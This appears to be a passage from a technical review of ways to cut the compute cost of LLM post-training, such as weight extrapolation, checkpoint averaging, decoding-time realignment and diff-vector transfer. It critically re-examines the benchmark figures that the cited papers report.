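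The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and three algorithms: DAPO, GRPO and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others to the same prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. (These averages come from the six individual scores, because some of the printed averages are off by up to 0.8 points.)

| Algorithm | 10% of the steps | 10% with AlphaRL | 40% of the steps | 40% with AlphaRL | Full run |
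|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.5 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 |

The reported speed-up of 2.5 times means stopping training at 40% of the steps. The extrapolated models then reach 95% to nearly 100% of the full run's accuracy, but the ordinary checkpoints at 40% already reach 86% to 91% of it, so only the difference is due to the method. AlphaRL closed 99% of the remaining gap to the full run's accuracy for DAPO, 59% for GRPO and 44% for RLOO. It improved accuracy in all three cases, but only the DAPO result supports the claim that 40% of a run can replace the whole.

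### Weight extrapolation with periodic returns to training

Wang and colleagues extrapolate all the weights from two checkpoints, at steps t_0 and t_1, to a later step t′:

W_t′ = W_t0 + β·(W_t1 − W_t0), with β = (t′ − t_0)/(t_1 − t_0).

If t_0 is the start of the run, this is ExPO with α = β − 1. They recommend placing t_0 at 20% to 30% of the steps taken so far, to skip the unstable beginning. Extrapolating from steps 0 and 300 gave the best result on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, when the target was step 900. Accuracy fell for later targets because errors in the estimated direction grow with the distance extrapolated.

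The remedy is to alternate extrapolation with real training. The developer trains for m real steps, moves the weights in the same direction as far as n more steps would at the same average speed, and resumes training from there. Each cycle applies ExPO with α = n/m, so 20 real steps and 100 projected ones give an α of 5.

That schedule reached an accuracy of 0.38 on AIME24 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100, a reported 6.1-fold speed-up. These figures fit a straight path fairly well, since the 180 real steps and eight or nine jumps of 100 in nine cycles add up to a nominal 980 to 1,080 steps, close to 1,100.

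The speed-up shrinks as the target rises. With a schedule of 100 real and 100 projected steps, reaching 0.40 took 900 real steps, and ordinary training took only 1.6 times as many. Two points on AIME24 amount to 0.6 of a problem, so either figure could change considerably with another test.

The results are more consistent when compared at fixed numbers of real steps. The scores are averages over AIME24, AIME25, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

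| Real training steps | Ordinary training | With re-grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| 400 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| 800 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| 1,200 | 45.9 | 46.8 |

By this measure, 200 steps with re-grounding did slightly better than 400 ordinary steps, and 400 steps with re-grounding did better than 800 ordinary ones. A speed-up of about two is therefore a more cautious estimate than 6.1. Searching for a good schedule could reduce the compute saved. Wang and colleagues put their re-grounded runs at about 700 GPU-hours each and their ordinary runs at about 2,000, so a developer who had to try three schedules would save nothing.

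Raising the learning rate tenfold to speed up training lowered AIME24 accuracy from 0.42 to 0.32. Wang and colleagues found that single gradients had a correlation below 0.03 with the main direction of movement. A higher learning rate enlarges each noisy step, whereas extrapolation enlarges the sum of 20 steps, in which some of the noise has already cancelled. If the noise is independent from step to step, the steady part is about √20, or 4.5, times as large relative to the noise in the sum as in one step.

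*RISE* (2026) instead uses the same kind of extrapolated model for distillation, which means training on its outputs. It treats the weights beyond the end of the observed path as an estimate of a more capable future checkpoint.

### Extrapolating the outputs

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the scores that two checkpoints give each possible next token, leaving the weights alone:

l_t′ = l_t0 + α·(l_t1 − l_t0).

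This raised average accuracy from 44.8% with ordinary RLVR to 46.7%, with gains on all four benchmarks. The suggested explanation is that the method continues the early improvement without the damage late training can do, such as a collapse in the variety of answers. The model trained with ordinary RLVR scored 17.9% on LiveCodeBench in this experiment, against 27% to 29% in the comparison of training budgets, so the two experiments evidently used different conditions.

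Like DeRa, output extrapolation runs two models for every token, so it is a poor replacement for training in a service that handles many requests. It could still help a developer check whether a direction is worth following before continuing the run.

### RELEX: one direction per tensor

Wei and colleagues use every early checkpoint in RELEX, rather than two of them. For each weight tensor (a matrix or vector of weights), the method works like this:

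1. Save the tensor after each of the first T steps, subtract its starting value, and write each difference as one long row of numbers.
2. Stack the rows and use singular value decomposition to find v_1, the single direction that accounts for most of the movement.
3. Compute how far the tensor had moved along that direction at each step: c_t = ⟨Δθ_t, v_1⟩.
4. Fit a line, c(t) = a·t + b, and read off its value at the target step.
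5. Add c(target)·v_1 to the tensor's starting value.

AlphaRL and RELEX use "rank one" differently. AlphaRL reduces each update to a rank-one matrix. RELEX allows the update to be any matrix, but changes only its scale as training proceeds.

Suppose a tensor has two weights, and its updates after steps 1, 2 and 3, in units of 10⁻⁵, are (1, 0.2), (2, −0.2) and (3, 0.2). The first weight moves steadily while the second jitters. The main direction is about (1, 0.03), and RELEX predicts an update of (10.0, 0.29) at step 10. A straight line from the start through step 3 would give (10, 0.67), with more than twice as much of the second weight's jitter.

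The calculation takes almost no compute. For 100 checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model, the main part is about 5,000 inner products, or 8×10¹³ operations, roughly as many as training the model on 1,700 tokens. Storage is more of a burden, because the checkpoints take up 1.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models on MATH, a set of competition problems, for 500 GRPO steps each. The extrapolation methods used the first 15% of the steps for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set.

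| Model or method | 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full training | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Plain weight extrapolation | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Output extrapolation | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

RELEX matches full training on the two smaller models and scores 1.1 points lower on the 8-billion-parameter model. With five harder competition benchmarks added, RELEX averages 30.0% against 28.4% for full training on the smallest model, 43.0% against 42.3% on the middle one, and 46.2% against 47.1% on the largest.

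The comparison probably understates how well ExPO can perform. Plain weight extrapolation from the start of the run uses the same formula with α set by the target step, so a jump from step 75 to step 500 means an α of 5.7. Wei and colleagues ran ExPO with one fixed α, while Zheng and colleagues choose it by a search. The 2.7-point gap between the two methods on the smallest model therefore reflects the choice of α, and perhaps of the starting checkpoint, more than any difference in principle.

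### How much of the gain came from extrapolation

A developer who stops at step 75 already has a trained model, so the useful baseline is that checkpoint rather than the base model. Wei and colleagues plot the checkpoint's accuracy but don't list it in their tables. The nearest figure they list is for RELEX's prediction of step 100, which scored 67.8% on the smallest model. Extending the prediction to step 500 added 3.8 points.

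If the real checkpoint at step 75 also scored about 67.8%, about a sixth of RELEX's 23.4-point gain over the base model came from extrapolation and the rest from real training. ExPO and AlphaRL, which scored 67.7% and 67.3%, would have added nothing. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the prediction for step 100 scored 79.6% and the prediction for step 500 scored 6.0 points higher, so extrapolation seems to contribute more there.

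The length of the full runs also makes the savings look larger. These runs continued until accuracy had levelled off, so some of their 500 steps improved it very little. If ordinary training had reached its final accuracy by step 300, for instance, stopping after 75 steps would save 75% of the necessary training, not 85%.

The number of observed steps matters as well, and the best choice differed between models. Wei and colleagues tried four lengths, with step 500 as the target:

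| Steps observed | 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.8% | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| 75 | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| 100 | 70.4% | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| 125 | 70.9% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

The headline results use the best length in each column, although the 8-billion-parameter model's 87.7% appears as 87.4% in the main comparison. A developer who picked one of the four lengths at random would get 70.9%, 84.6% and 86.7% on average. These results are still close to full training, at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 points lower, and take a quarter of the compute or less. But observing more steps did not reliably improve the results, which is odd if every step adds information about one fixed direction.

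Long extrapolations are much riskier. The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when extrapolating from 50 observed steps to step 1,000, but the results show the 1.5-billion-parameter model falling from 70.8% at step 500 to 66.3% at step 1,000. The 8-billion-parameter model fell to 22.7%, far below its score before any training.

Trying several targets at least takes little compute when a program can mark the answers. Testing ten targets on 500 held-out problems each takes 5,000 answers, about as many as Khatri and colleagues generate in seven training steps. A forecast from the training log can't easily replace these tests. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found reward curves in reinforcement learning hard to predict with either language models or curve-fitting methods. It also found few signs in the logs that a run would fail.

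### A less favourable test of straight lines

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, compared AlphaRL and a linear extrapolation of all the weights with ordinary GRPO, giving each 250 steps. Neither did better than GRPO on the larger models. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.1% with GRPO, and 21.6% and 22.7% with the two linear methods. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% with GRPO, and 25.0% and 26.2% with the linear methods.

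They also fitted lines to the strongest term of the update over ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameters, R² was negative, which means the prediction was worse than using the average of the later values. This is consistent with the R² above 0.98 that Wei and colleagues report, which measures how closely a line matches the steps it was fitted to. Saving compute depends on predicting later steps, which is harder.

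Chen and colleagues' own method, NExt, trains low-rank adapters for 150 steps and saves a checkpoint every ten steps. A small neural network learns from these checkpoints to predict the change over the following 50 steps. The developer applies 1.5 times the predicted change and then trains for another 100 steps. The total is 250 training steps instead of 400, a 37.5% reduction.

NExt beat the 400-step GRPO runs for all four model sizes, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 points. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the curved prediction. When Wei and colleagues replaced RELEX's line with a neural network, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.5% at step 200 but rose from 71.6% to 72.1% at step 500. A cubic polynomial scored 17.8% at step 200 and almost zero after that, because a cubic term grows nearly 300-fold between steps 75 and 500.

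### Why accuracy holds while the weights drift

RELEX's predicted weights end up far from the real ones. Wei and colleagues compared the predicted and real updates for the smallest model, predicting from the first 75 steps. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.72 at step 100 to 0.35 at step 500, when the predicted update was also 2.7 times as long as the real one. The predicted model still scored as well as the real one.

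Their explanation is that RELEX removes noise. In the one tensor they show in detail, the main direction accounted for 81.4% of the variance in the first five directions and grew smoothly, while the other four fluctuated. Keeping those four in the extrapolation lowered accuracy at step 500 from 71.6% to 70.6%, and fitting lines to the raw weights lowered it to 70.7%. These results favour the explanation, but the differences are small. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points on MATH's 5,000 test problems, and all the variants are based on the same training run.

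Noise can also produce most of the measurements that make the path look simple. Suppose the weights moved completely at random, with no steady drift at all. The distance from the start would then grow with the square root of the number of steps, by a factor of 2.6 between steps 75 and 500, while a straight line would extend it 6.7 times. The same assumption fixes everything else that RELEX would find:

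| Measurement | Reported | Purely random movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direction similarity, step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Direction similarity, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted length divided by real length, step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Predicted length divided by real length, step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Main direction's share of the first five | 81.4% | 84% |
| R² of the line | above 0.98 for most tensors | 0.96 |

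So an R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence of a steady path than it seems, and most of the distance the weights covered in this run was probably noise. It can't all have been noise, because moving further in a random direction would not have raised accuracy. Somewhere in the update there must be a steady part that is small in length and large in effect. (The single-weight fits by Wang and colleagues were well above the level for random movement, but their main run was much longer, which gives a steady drift time to outgrow the noise.)

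*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured that difference in effect using a ratio called leverage. Leverage is the KL divergence that an update causes in the model's next-token probabilities, divided by the divergence that a random update of the same size causes. RLVR updates had a leverage of roughly 400 to 1,500 across several released models.

For RELEX at step 500, the part of the predicted update perpendicular to the real one is 2.7 × √(1 − 0.35²), or about 2.5, times as long as the whole real update. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so if that part has no more effect than a random change, it produces 2.5²/1,500 to 2.5²/400, or 0.4% to 1.6%, of the KL divergence that the real update produces. The predicted weights can therefore be far from those reached by actual training and still give nearly the same outputs.

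This is a rough estimate, since the leverage figures come from other models and the leftovers of real gradients probably matter more than random numbers do. It suggests a different explanation for RELEX's success, which is that extrapolation works mainly because the remaining noise is nearly harmless, though removing noise helps a little. Because of the square in the formula, doubling the length of the jump quadruples the effect of the errors, so the noise stops being harmless when the jump is long enough.

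### Extrapolating between two code models

AlphaRL, re-grounding and RELEX each extrapolate along a single run in which accuracy was rising. *Correctness vs Efficiency* instead extrapolates between two finished runs, and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

The two runs started from the same SFT checkpoint but used different rewards. The strict reward required a program to pass all its tests. Looser rewards counted only tests with inputs shorter than a given limit, so a slow brute-force program could still earn full reward. Extrapolating past the strict model led to fewer time and memory failures but more wrong answers.

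The result agrees with the first-order argument for ExPO. The two models solved about the same share of hard problems, so extrapolating along the line between them was not expected to change that share. They did differ in how fast their programs ran, and speed kept changing beyond the strict model. A model extrapolated past the strict one by the full distance between the two wrote correct programs that ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's, over 141 problems that both had solved.

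The flat average also hid changes in which problems were solved. Among the hard problems, 24.4% were solved at every point along the line, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. An extrapolated RLVR model may likewise match the fully trained one's accuracy while solving different problems. Anyone planning to replace a full run should compare the two models' answers problem by problem, which takes no extra generation.

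The weight difference between the two code models was high-rank, unlike the simple updates that AlphaRL relies on. A further test combined a model that was better on the first attempt with one that was better over many attempts. Blending the two worked well, but extrapolating beyond them added only modest gains.

### Learned reward models

Wang and colleagues leave open whether training with a learned reward model follows an equally straight path. Even if it does, extrapolating along that path may not improve the model. In RLVR on mathematics, the reward is close to what the developer wants, so progress along the path is mostly real progress. But a learned reward model can be over-optimized, so moving further along the path can raise the reward while making the responses worse.

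If the true score follows the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted and peaks at step 300 of an RLHF run, the model has about 60% of the peak gain after 75 steps. If extrapolated weights behave like weights reached by training and distance grows in proportion to steps, extrapolating to step 300 reaches the peak, extrapolating to step 500 gives 82% of the peak gain, and extrapolating to step 815 gives no gain. The score from the training reward model would rise throughout, so the developer could not use it to decide where to stop. AlphaRL would have the same problem if its target accuracy were replaced with a target reward.

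Removing noise does not remove a reward model's bias. A reward model that consistently gives long answers higher scores pushes the weights the same way at every step. That push adds up just as a real improvement does, so RELEX would keep it as part of the main direction. Re-grounding corrects errors in the extrapolated path, but it uses the same reward model and so has the same bias.

RLHF also often relies on a stronger KL penalty than these runs used. Wang and colleagues trained without one, and Wei and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. A line fitted to the first steps, when the penalty is still weak, would move the weights farther than training with the penalty would.

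These methods will carry over only if the early direction contains more preference than bias, quality is still rising at the target step, and an independent scorer chooses that target. The experiment with code models suggests a possible safeguard. A developer could do one short run against a biased reward model and another against a better one, then extrapolate from the first result past the second, which should reduce the bias. This would take two runs instead of one and would also enlarge every other difference between the two results.

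Shiromani found that leverage stayed roughly constant as the weights moved in controlled GRPO runs, but fell in DPO runs with the standard loss. At a moderate learning rate, it typically fell by about 40% each time the weights' distance doubled. Early DPO steps therefore change the outputs more, relative to their length, than late ones do, which is consistent with ExPO's good result from a fifth of a run. But leverage counts every change in the outputs, so it rises as readily when answers get longer as when they get better.

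## Averaging, rescaling and transferring finished runs

A developer who has finished one or more alignment runs can often produce another model from them without another full run. Averaging combines several trained models into one. Rescaling changes how strongly a single model is aligned. Transfer adds one model's weight update to a different base model. All three reuse completed training, so the compute they save depends on whether that training would have happened anyway.

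### Averaging models from separate runs

If M models start from the same checkpoint θ_0, their average is

θ_avg = (θ_1 + … + θ_M)/M = θ_0 + (Δθ_1 + … + Δθ_M)/M.

If each update combines a part shared by all the runs with a part that differs randomly between them, averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the random part. The random parts point in unrelated directions, so the average of M of them is shorter than any one by a factor of √M, or half as long with four runs. Averaging does not remove errors that every run makes, such as writing long answers because a biased reward model favored them. The method also relies on mode connectivity, which models trained from the same checkpoint usually have.

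Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, built a full RLHF recipe around averaging and tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each round has three steps:

1. Train two models from the same start, with the prompts in a different order. The KL penalty compares each model with a moving average of its own recent weights instead of the SFT checkpoint, so the penalty loosens as training goes on.
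2. Merge the two models by spherical interpolation.
3. Move the merged model back toward the start, keeping 30% of its update, and begin the next round from there.

The two updates were almost perpendicular, although the runs differed only in prompt order. In the simple picture above, the cosine of the angle between the updates equals the shared part's fraction of each update's squared length. A cosine of 0.05, for example, would make the shared part only 22% as long as each update. RELEX's results similarly suggested that most of the movement is noise and that a small steady part accounts for most of the effect.

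The average of two perpendicular updates is only 71% as long as either, so the merged model is closer to the starting model than either run is. Spherical interpolation restores the length. With equal weights, it multiplies the average update by 1/cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between the two updates. At 90 degrees this factor is 1.41, which is equivalent to applying ExPO to the average with an α of 0.41. Relative to either run, this lengthens the shared part of the update by a factor of 1.41 without lengthening the random part. Ramé and colleagues found that spherical interpolation gave higher rewards than plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL.

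The reward came from the same reward model used in training, so the side-by-side comparisons with other models are better evidence. These score each answer from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). The table shows the results against Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model.

| Model | Training steps so far | Score against Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| One run with the moving-average penalty | 9,000 | 0.07 |
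| WARP, one round | 18,000 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 46,000 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 66,000 | 0.17 |

WARP therefore uses more compute to get a better model. Ramé and colleagues call the extra compute "a feature rather than a bug", because developers can use a larger alignment budget to improve quality. The comparison has no single run of 46,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from merging and how much from longer training.

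### When averaging saves compute

Splitting one long run into several short ones and averaging them is unlikely to save compute. Suppose every step adds a fixed amount of useful movement and some independent noise. After T steps, one run has useful movement proportional to T and noise proportional to √T. Averaging M runs of T/M steps each gives 1/M of both. Multiplying the averaged update by M reproduces the long run, for the same total number of steps. The short runs can run in parallel, so the developer gets the result sooner but uses the same number of GPU-hours.

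Averaging saves compute when the runs already exist. A developer who has tried five learning rates has five models and would normally keep one. Averaging the best two or three requires no more training, only an evaluation. This was the original use of "model soups", which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022 as an alternative to picking the best model from a sweep. Clearly bad runs should stay out of the average, because some settings in a DPO sweep produce models worse than the SFT checkpoint.

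Averaging checkpoints from a single run takes even less compute, but offers less gain because the checkpoints share most of their noise. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) tested this on a SimPO run with low-rank adapters, weighting checkpoints by metrics such as loss. The best merged model scored 0.99% higher than the final checkpoint on a mixture of ToxiGen and TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods). That model was chosen from many merges by its score on the same benchmarks, so the true gain is probably smaller.

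### Averaging back toward the start

Averaging the SFT checkpoint with the aligned model can recover abilities that preference training damaged. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared many remedies for this loss, called the alignment tax, and found this kind of averaging particularly effective. It also proposed varying the averaging ratio across parts of the network to raise the reward while keeping the overall tax the same.

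Moving a trained model part of the way back to its starting point can recover much of what it lost on other tasks while giving up little answer quality. If training stopped where answer quality peaks, and quality falls with the square of the distance from that peak, moving 20% of the way back gives up only 4% of the gain in quality. If the loss on other tasks grew in proportion to the distance from the starting point, the same move recovers 20% of that loss. A model stopped well before the peak would lose much more quality when moved back, because it is still on the steep part of the curve.

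Hu and colleagues found that blending a pretrained model with its instruct version can restore calibration while keeping or improving accuracy. Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, can't improve accuracy because it only adjusts how confident the model is. But in their tests, safety scores changed abruptly among blends close to the instruct version, so a developer also needs to test refusals and toxicity.

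*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two related methods. PAFT runs SFT and DPO separately from the same pretrained model, on different data, and averages the resulting models. The two stages can run in parallel, but both still use compute. Online merging optimizers blend the SFT update into every DPO step rather than merging only at the end.

### Merging in models from 2025 and 2026

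Cohere merged separately trained expert models to build Command A, its model for businesses, but the merged model still needed further training. The technical report, *Command A* (2025), calls merging "a coarse operation" that may leave the combined abilities poorly matched inside the network. A few SFT steps, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than in the main SFT stage, brought many scores up to or above those of the individual experts. A later polishing stage also repaired losses from merging, and the largest improvement was in human preference.

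The arrangement can still save compute over several releases. If six experts each take the same compute to train and only one needs new data, a developer can retrain that expert using about a sixth of the compute needed to train all six, then repeat the merge and the polishing.

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used merging to protect the original model's abilities while adapting it to Wolof, a West African language. After SFT came DPO on 233,804 preference pairs from Olmo 3's dataset, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. The best merge gave a weight of one third each to the base, SFT and DPO models. Rearranging that average gives

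θ = θ_base + (2/3)·(θ_SFT − θ_base) + (1/3)·(θ_DPO − θ_SFT).

The merged model therefore keeps two thirds of the SFT update and one third of the DPO update. The search gave the DPO update so little weight that a much shorter DPO run might have been enough, which is worth testing before the next full run.

### Changing the strength of alignment without retraining

Finding a good KL coefficient β normally takes several runs. In Ramé and colleagues' runs with the usual fixed reference, the reward reached about −0.62 with a β of 0.1 and about −0.46 with a β of 0.01. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, largely because the model was exploiting the reward model.

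Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to estimate the results of other values of β from one trained model. Their method is DeRa, whose serving cost came up at the start. The derivation begins with the best solution to the penalised objective:

π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Dividing β by a number λ raises the exponential to the power λ. The exponential is itself proportional to π_β/π_ref, so

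π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]^λ.

Taking logarithms gives

log π_(β/λ) = (1 − λ)·log π_ref + λ·log π_β + constant.

Mixing the log-probabilities of the reference and aligned models therefore gives the model that a different penalty would have produced. A λ of 0 gives the reference, 1 gives the aligned model, and 2 corresponds to half the penalty. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 20% and the aligned model gives it 50%. Training has multiplied the token's odds by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1. Setting λ to 2 multiplies the original odds by 16 instead, which gives odds of 4:1 and a probability of 80%.

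The result is exact for whole answers, but DeRa applies the formula to each token separately, which makes it an approximation. For example, suppose the reference model chooses two opening words equally often. The first leads to an excellent answer half the time and a terrible one the other half, while the second always leads to a fairly good answer. If the factors exp(r/β) for these answers are 4, 0 and 2, both openings average 2, so the aligned model still chooses them equally often and DeRa leaves them at 50% each for any λ. The exact solution for λ = 2 squares the factors, which raises the averages to 8 and 4, so it chooses the first opening 67% of the time.

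This error seems to be small in practice. Liu and colleagues used six penalties, from 0.2 down to 0.01, to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and compared them with DeRa versions of the model trained at 0.1. PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The retrained and DeRa models had similar win rates, even where λ was above 1, and both showed that a penalty of 0.1 was too strong. That comparison used reinforcement learning, whereas a short DPO run may stop far from the best solution for its β. If it does, λ still adjusts the strength but no longer corresponds to a particular penalty.

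Large values of λ have the same problem as large extrapolations of the weights. On a task of rewriting arguments in natural prose, a λ of 2 reduced invented content, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. The error analysis in *EpiCoDe* helps explain when this goes wrong. At λ = 2, the mixture is twice the aligned model's score minus the reference's. Suppose the errors in the reference's scores are 1.5 times as large as the aligned model's. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the mixture's errors are 2.5 times as large as the aligned model's, but if the models err in the same way, they are only half as large. An SFT checkpoint and the model trained from it should share many errors, which makes them a good pair.

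DeRa is useful mainly for finding a good value of β. Based on Zephyr's compute use, training with six values of β and checking each result takes about 73 GPU-hours. Training once, using DeRa to try the other five values, and training again at the best one takes about 26 GPU-hours, or 64% less. DeRa can't replace a search over learning rates, because its derivation assumes that training finds the best solution whatever the learning rate.

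A developer can also blend the models' weights instead of their outputs, which requires serving only one model. The two methods give nearly the same result when outputs change linearly with the weights. Blending weights with λ above 1 is ExPO. Liu and colleagues found that blending weights works but performs somewhat worse than blending outputs.

### Flexible realignment

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra compute DeRa needs during serving by training a single model to imitate the mixture, a method they call training-time realignment. For each token of a training text, the method mixes the reference and aligned models' scores using the chosen λ, then trains the single model to match the resulting probabilities.

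Their main test shortened the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The aligned model was DeepScaleR, which was trained from this model in 3,800 A100-hours. Each realignment took 200 steps, with 16 texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per step. For models with N parameters, each token takes 6N operations for the model in training and 2N for each of the other two. At this total of 10N per token, a realignment takes about 3×10^17 operations, or roughly one A100-hour.

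The table averages accuracy over AIME24, AIME25 and MATH-500. The last column shows how many fewer tokens each model used than the original.

| Model | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.3% | none |
| DeepScaleR | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Realigned, λ = 0.5 | 50.3% | 17.4% |
| Realigned, λ = 1.5 | 52.4% | 37.5% |
| Realigned, λ = 2 | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| Realigned, λ = 5 | 47.6% | 47.8% |
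| Realigned, λ = 10 | 45.4% | 50.8% |
| Realigned again with λ = 2 | 45.2% | 54.6% |
| Realigned a third time | 35.3% | 60.5% |

The paper's headline result is a 54.6% cut in tokens "without any performance degradation". This is true relative to the original model, but the realigned model is nearly six points less accurate than DeepScaleR. The best practical result is at λ = 1.5 or 2, where accuracy is about the same as DeepScaleR's and answers are shorter. Each extra setting takes about an hour of training, against 3,800 hours to repeat DeepScaleR's run with a different penalty, though the method still requires the original 3,800-hour run.

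Zhu and colleagues also tested mixing on chat models trained with DPO. For comparison, they built a version that needs only one set of weights. It inserts a trainable copy of the bottom layer, sends the input along both the old and the new path, and mixes the scores at the end. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Full DPO | DeRa, λ = 2 | Extra layer, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
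| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.2% | 28.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 25.2% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11.4% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.4% | 4.5% | 7.2% |

Doubling the alignment strength greatly helped the two larger models, which suggests that their DPO runs stopped short of the best point. It seems to have damaged the two smaller ones, but the paper prints identical AlpacaEval figures, including raw win rates, for DeRa on both small models, so at least one of those entries is probably a copying error. Stronger alignment also hurt performance in a way that AlpacaEval does not measure. With the extra layer at λ = 2, the larger Qwen model scored 5.6 on the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, compared with 7.8 for full DPO.

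### Adding one model's update to another base

A new base model normally needs post-training from the beginning, even if its developer has just finished post-training the previous version. Transfer tries to avoid repeating that work. With θ_old and θ_new as the two base models and θ_old′ as the post-trained version of the old one,

θ_new′ ≈ θ_new + (θ_old′ − θ_old).

Like extrapolation, this takes almost no compute. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, call the quantity in brackets a diff vector. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, use the same formula. Both papers rest on the hypothesis that similar training changes two closely related base models in similar ways. In support of this, Cao and colleagues found that the weight updates that produced the instruct versions of Llama 3 and Llama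 3.1 were clearly similar, while updates from very different training data were almost perpendicular.

Both papers move the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Adding it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model raised the IFEval score from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. So the update turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. In the conference version of their paper, Lin and colleagues also report a gain of 15.7 points on LiveCodeBench.

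The most relevant baseline for a developer is the old instruct model, which is already available. The table shows the average of each paper's reported scores, over six benchmarks for Lin and colleagues and twelve for Cao and colleagues.

| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base plus Llama 3 update | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 8 billion | 60.9 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| Cao and colleagues, 8 billion | 58.9 | 59.9 | 66.3 |
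| Cao and colleagues, 70 billion | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

Cao and colleagues report that the transferred 70-billion-parameter model reaches about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, but the old Llama 3 Instruct does too. On these benchmarks, a developer would therefore have gained almost nothing by moving the update to the new base, and most of Llama 3.1's improvement came from better post-training. The reverse transfer supports this conclusion. In Lin and colleagues' tests, adding Llama 3.1's update to the old 8-billion-parameter base raised the average to 63.8, almost three points above Llama 3 Instruct.

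Transfer is more useful when the new base model has been trained on information that the old one lacks. Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject and then added the existing instruct update. The resulting models correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the ordinary instruct models answered none correctly. The 70-billion-parameter version kept most of its other abilities, but the smaller one lost 9 points on HumanEval and 11 on a test of tool use. Without transfer, the developer would have had to repeat the post-training or skip it.

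Specialised fine-tuning also carries over, with some loss. When Cao and colleagues moved a medical model's update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, its average on six medical tests fell from 93.0 to 89.8, while its IFEval score rose from 52.3% to 75.4%. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct on three languages and moved each update to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% for Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% for Malagasy. It fell slightly for Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3 Instruct.

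The best evidence on transferring preference training comes from Tulu 3, which started from Llama 3.1 and has public checkpoints after both SFT and DPO. Lin and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3.1 base from each checkpoint and added the differences to Llama 3. Going from SFT to DPO raised GSM8K by 7.9 points in the original models and 9.3 in the transferred ones, and IFEval by 9.7 and 13.8 points, so DPO's contribution to these skills transferred completely. But the transferred update contained SFT and DPO together, so the test doesn't show that a DPO update alone works on a different SFT checkpoint. The formula doesn't guarantee that refusals transfer, and the benchmarks in both papers leave out safety, so a transferred model needs its own refusal tests.

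### How closely related the bases must be

The two bases need the same architecture and tokenizer so that their weights correspond, and a common origin so that their neurons match. Even then, the transfer doesn't work if the bases' weights have come to differ too much.

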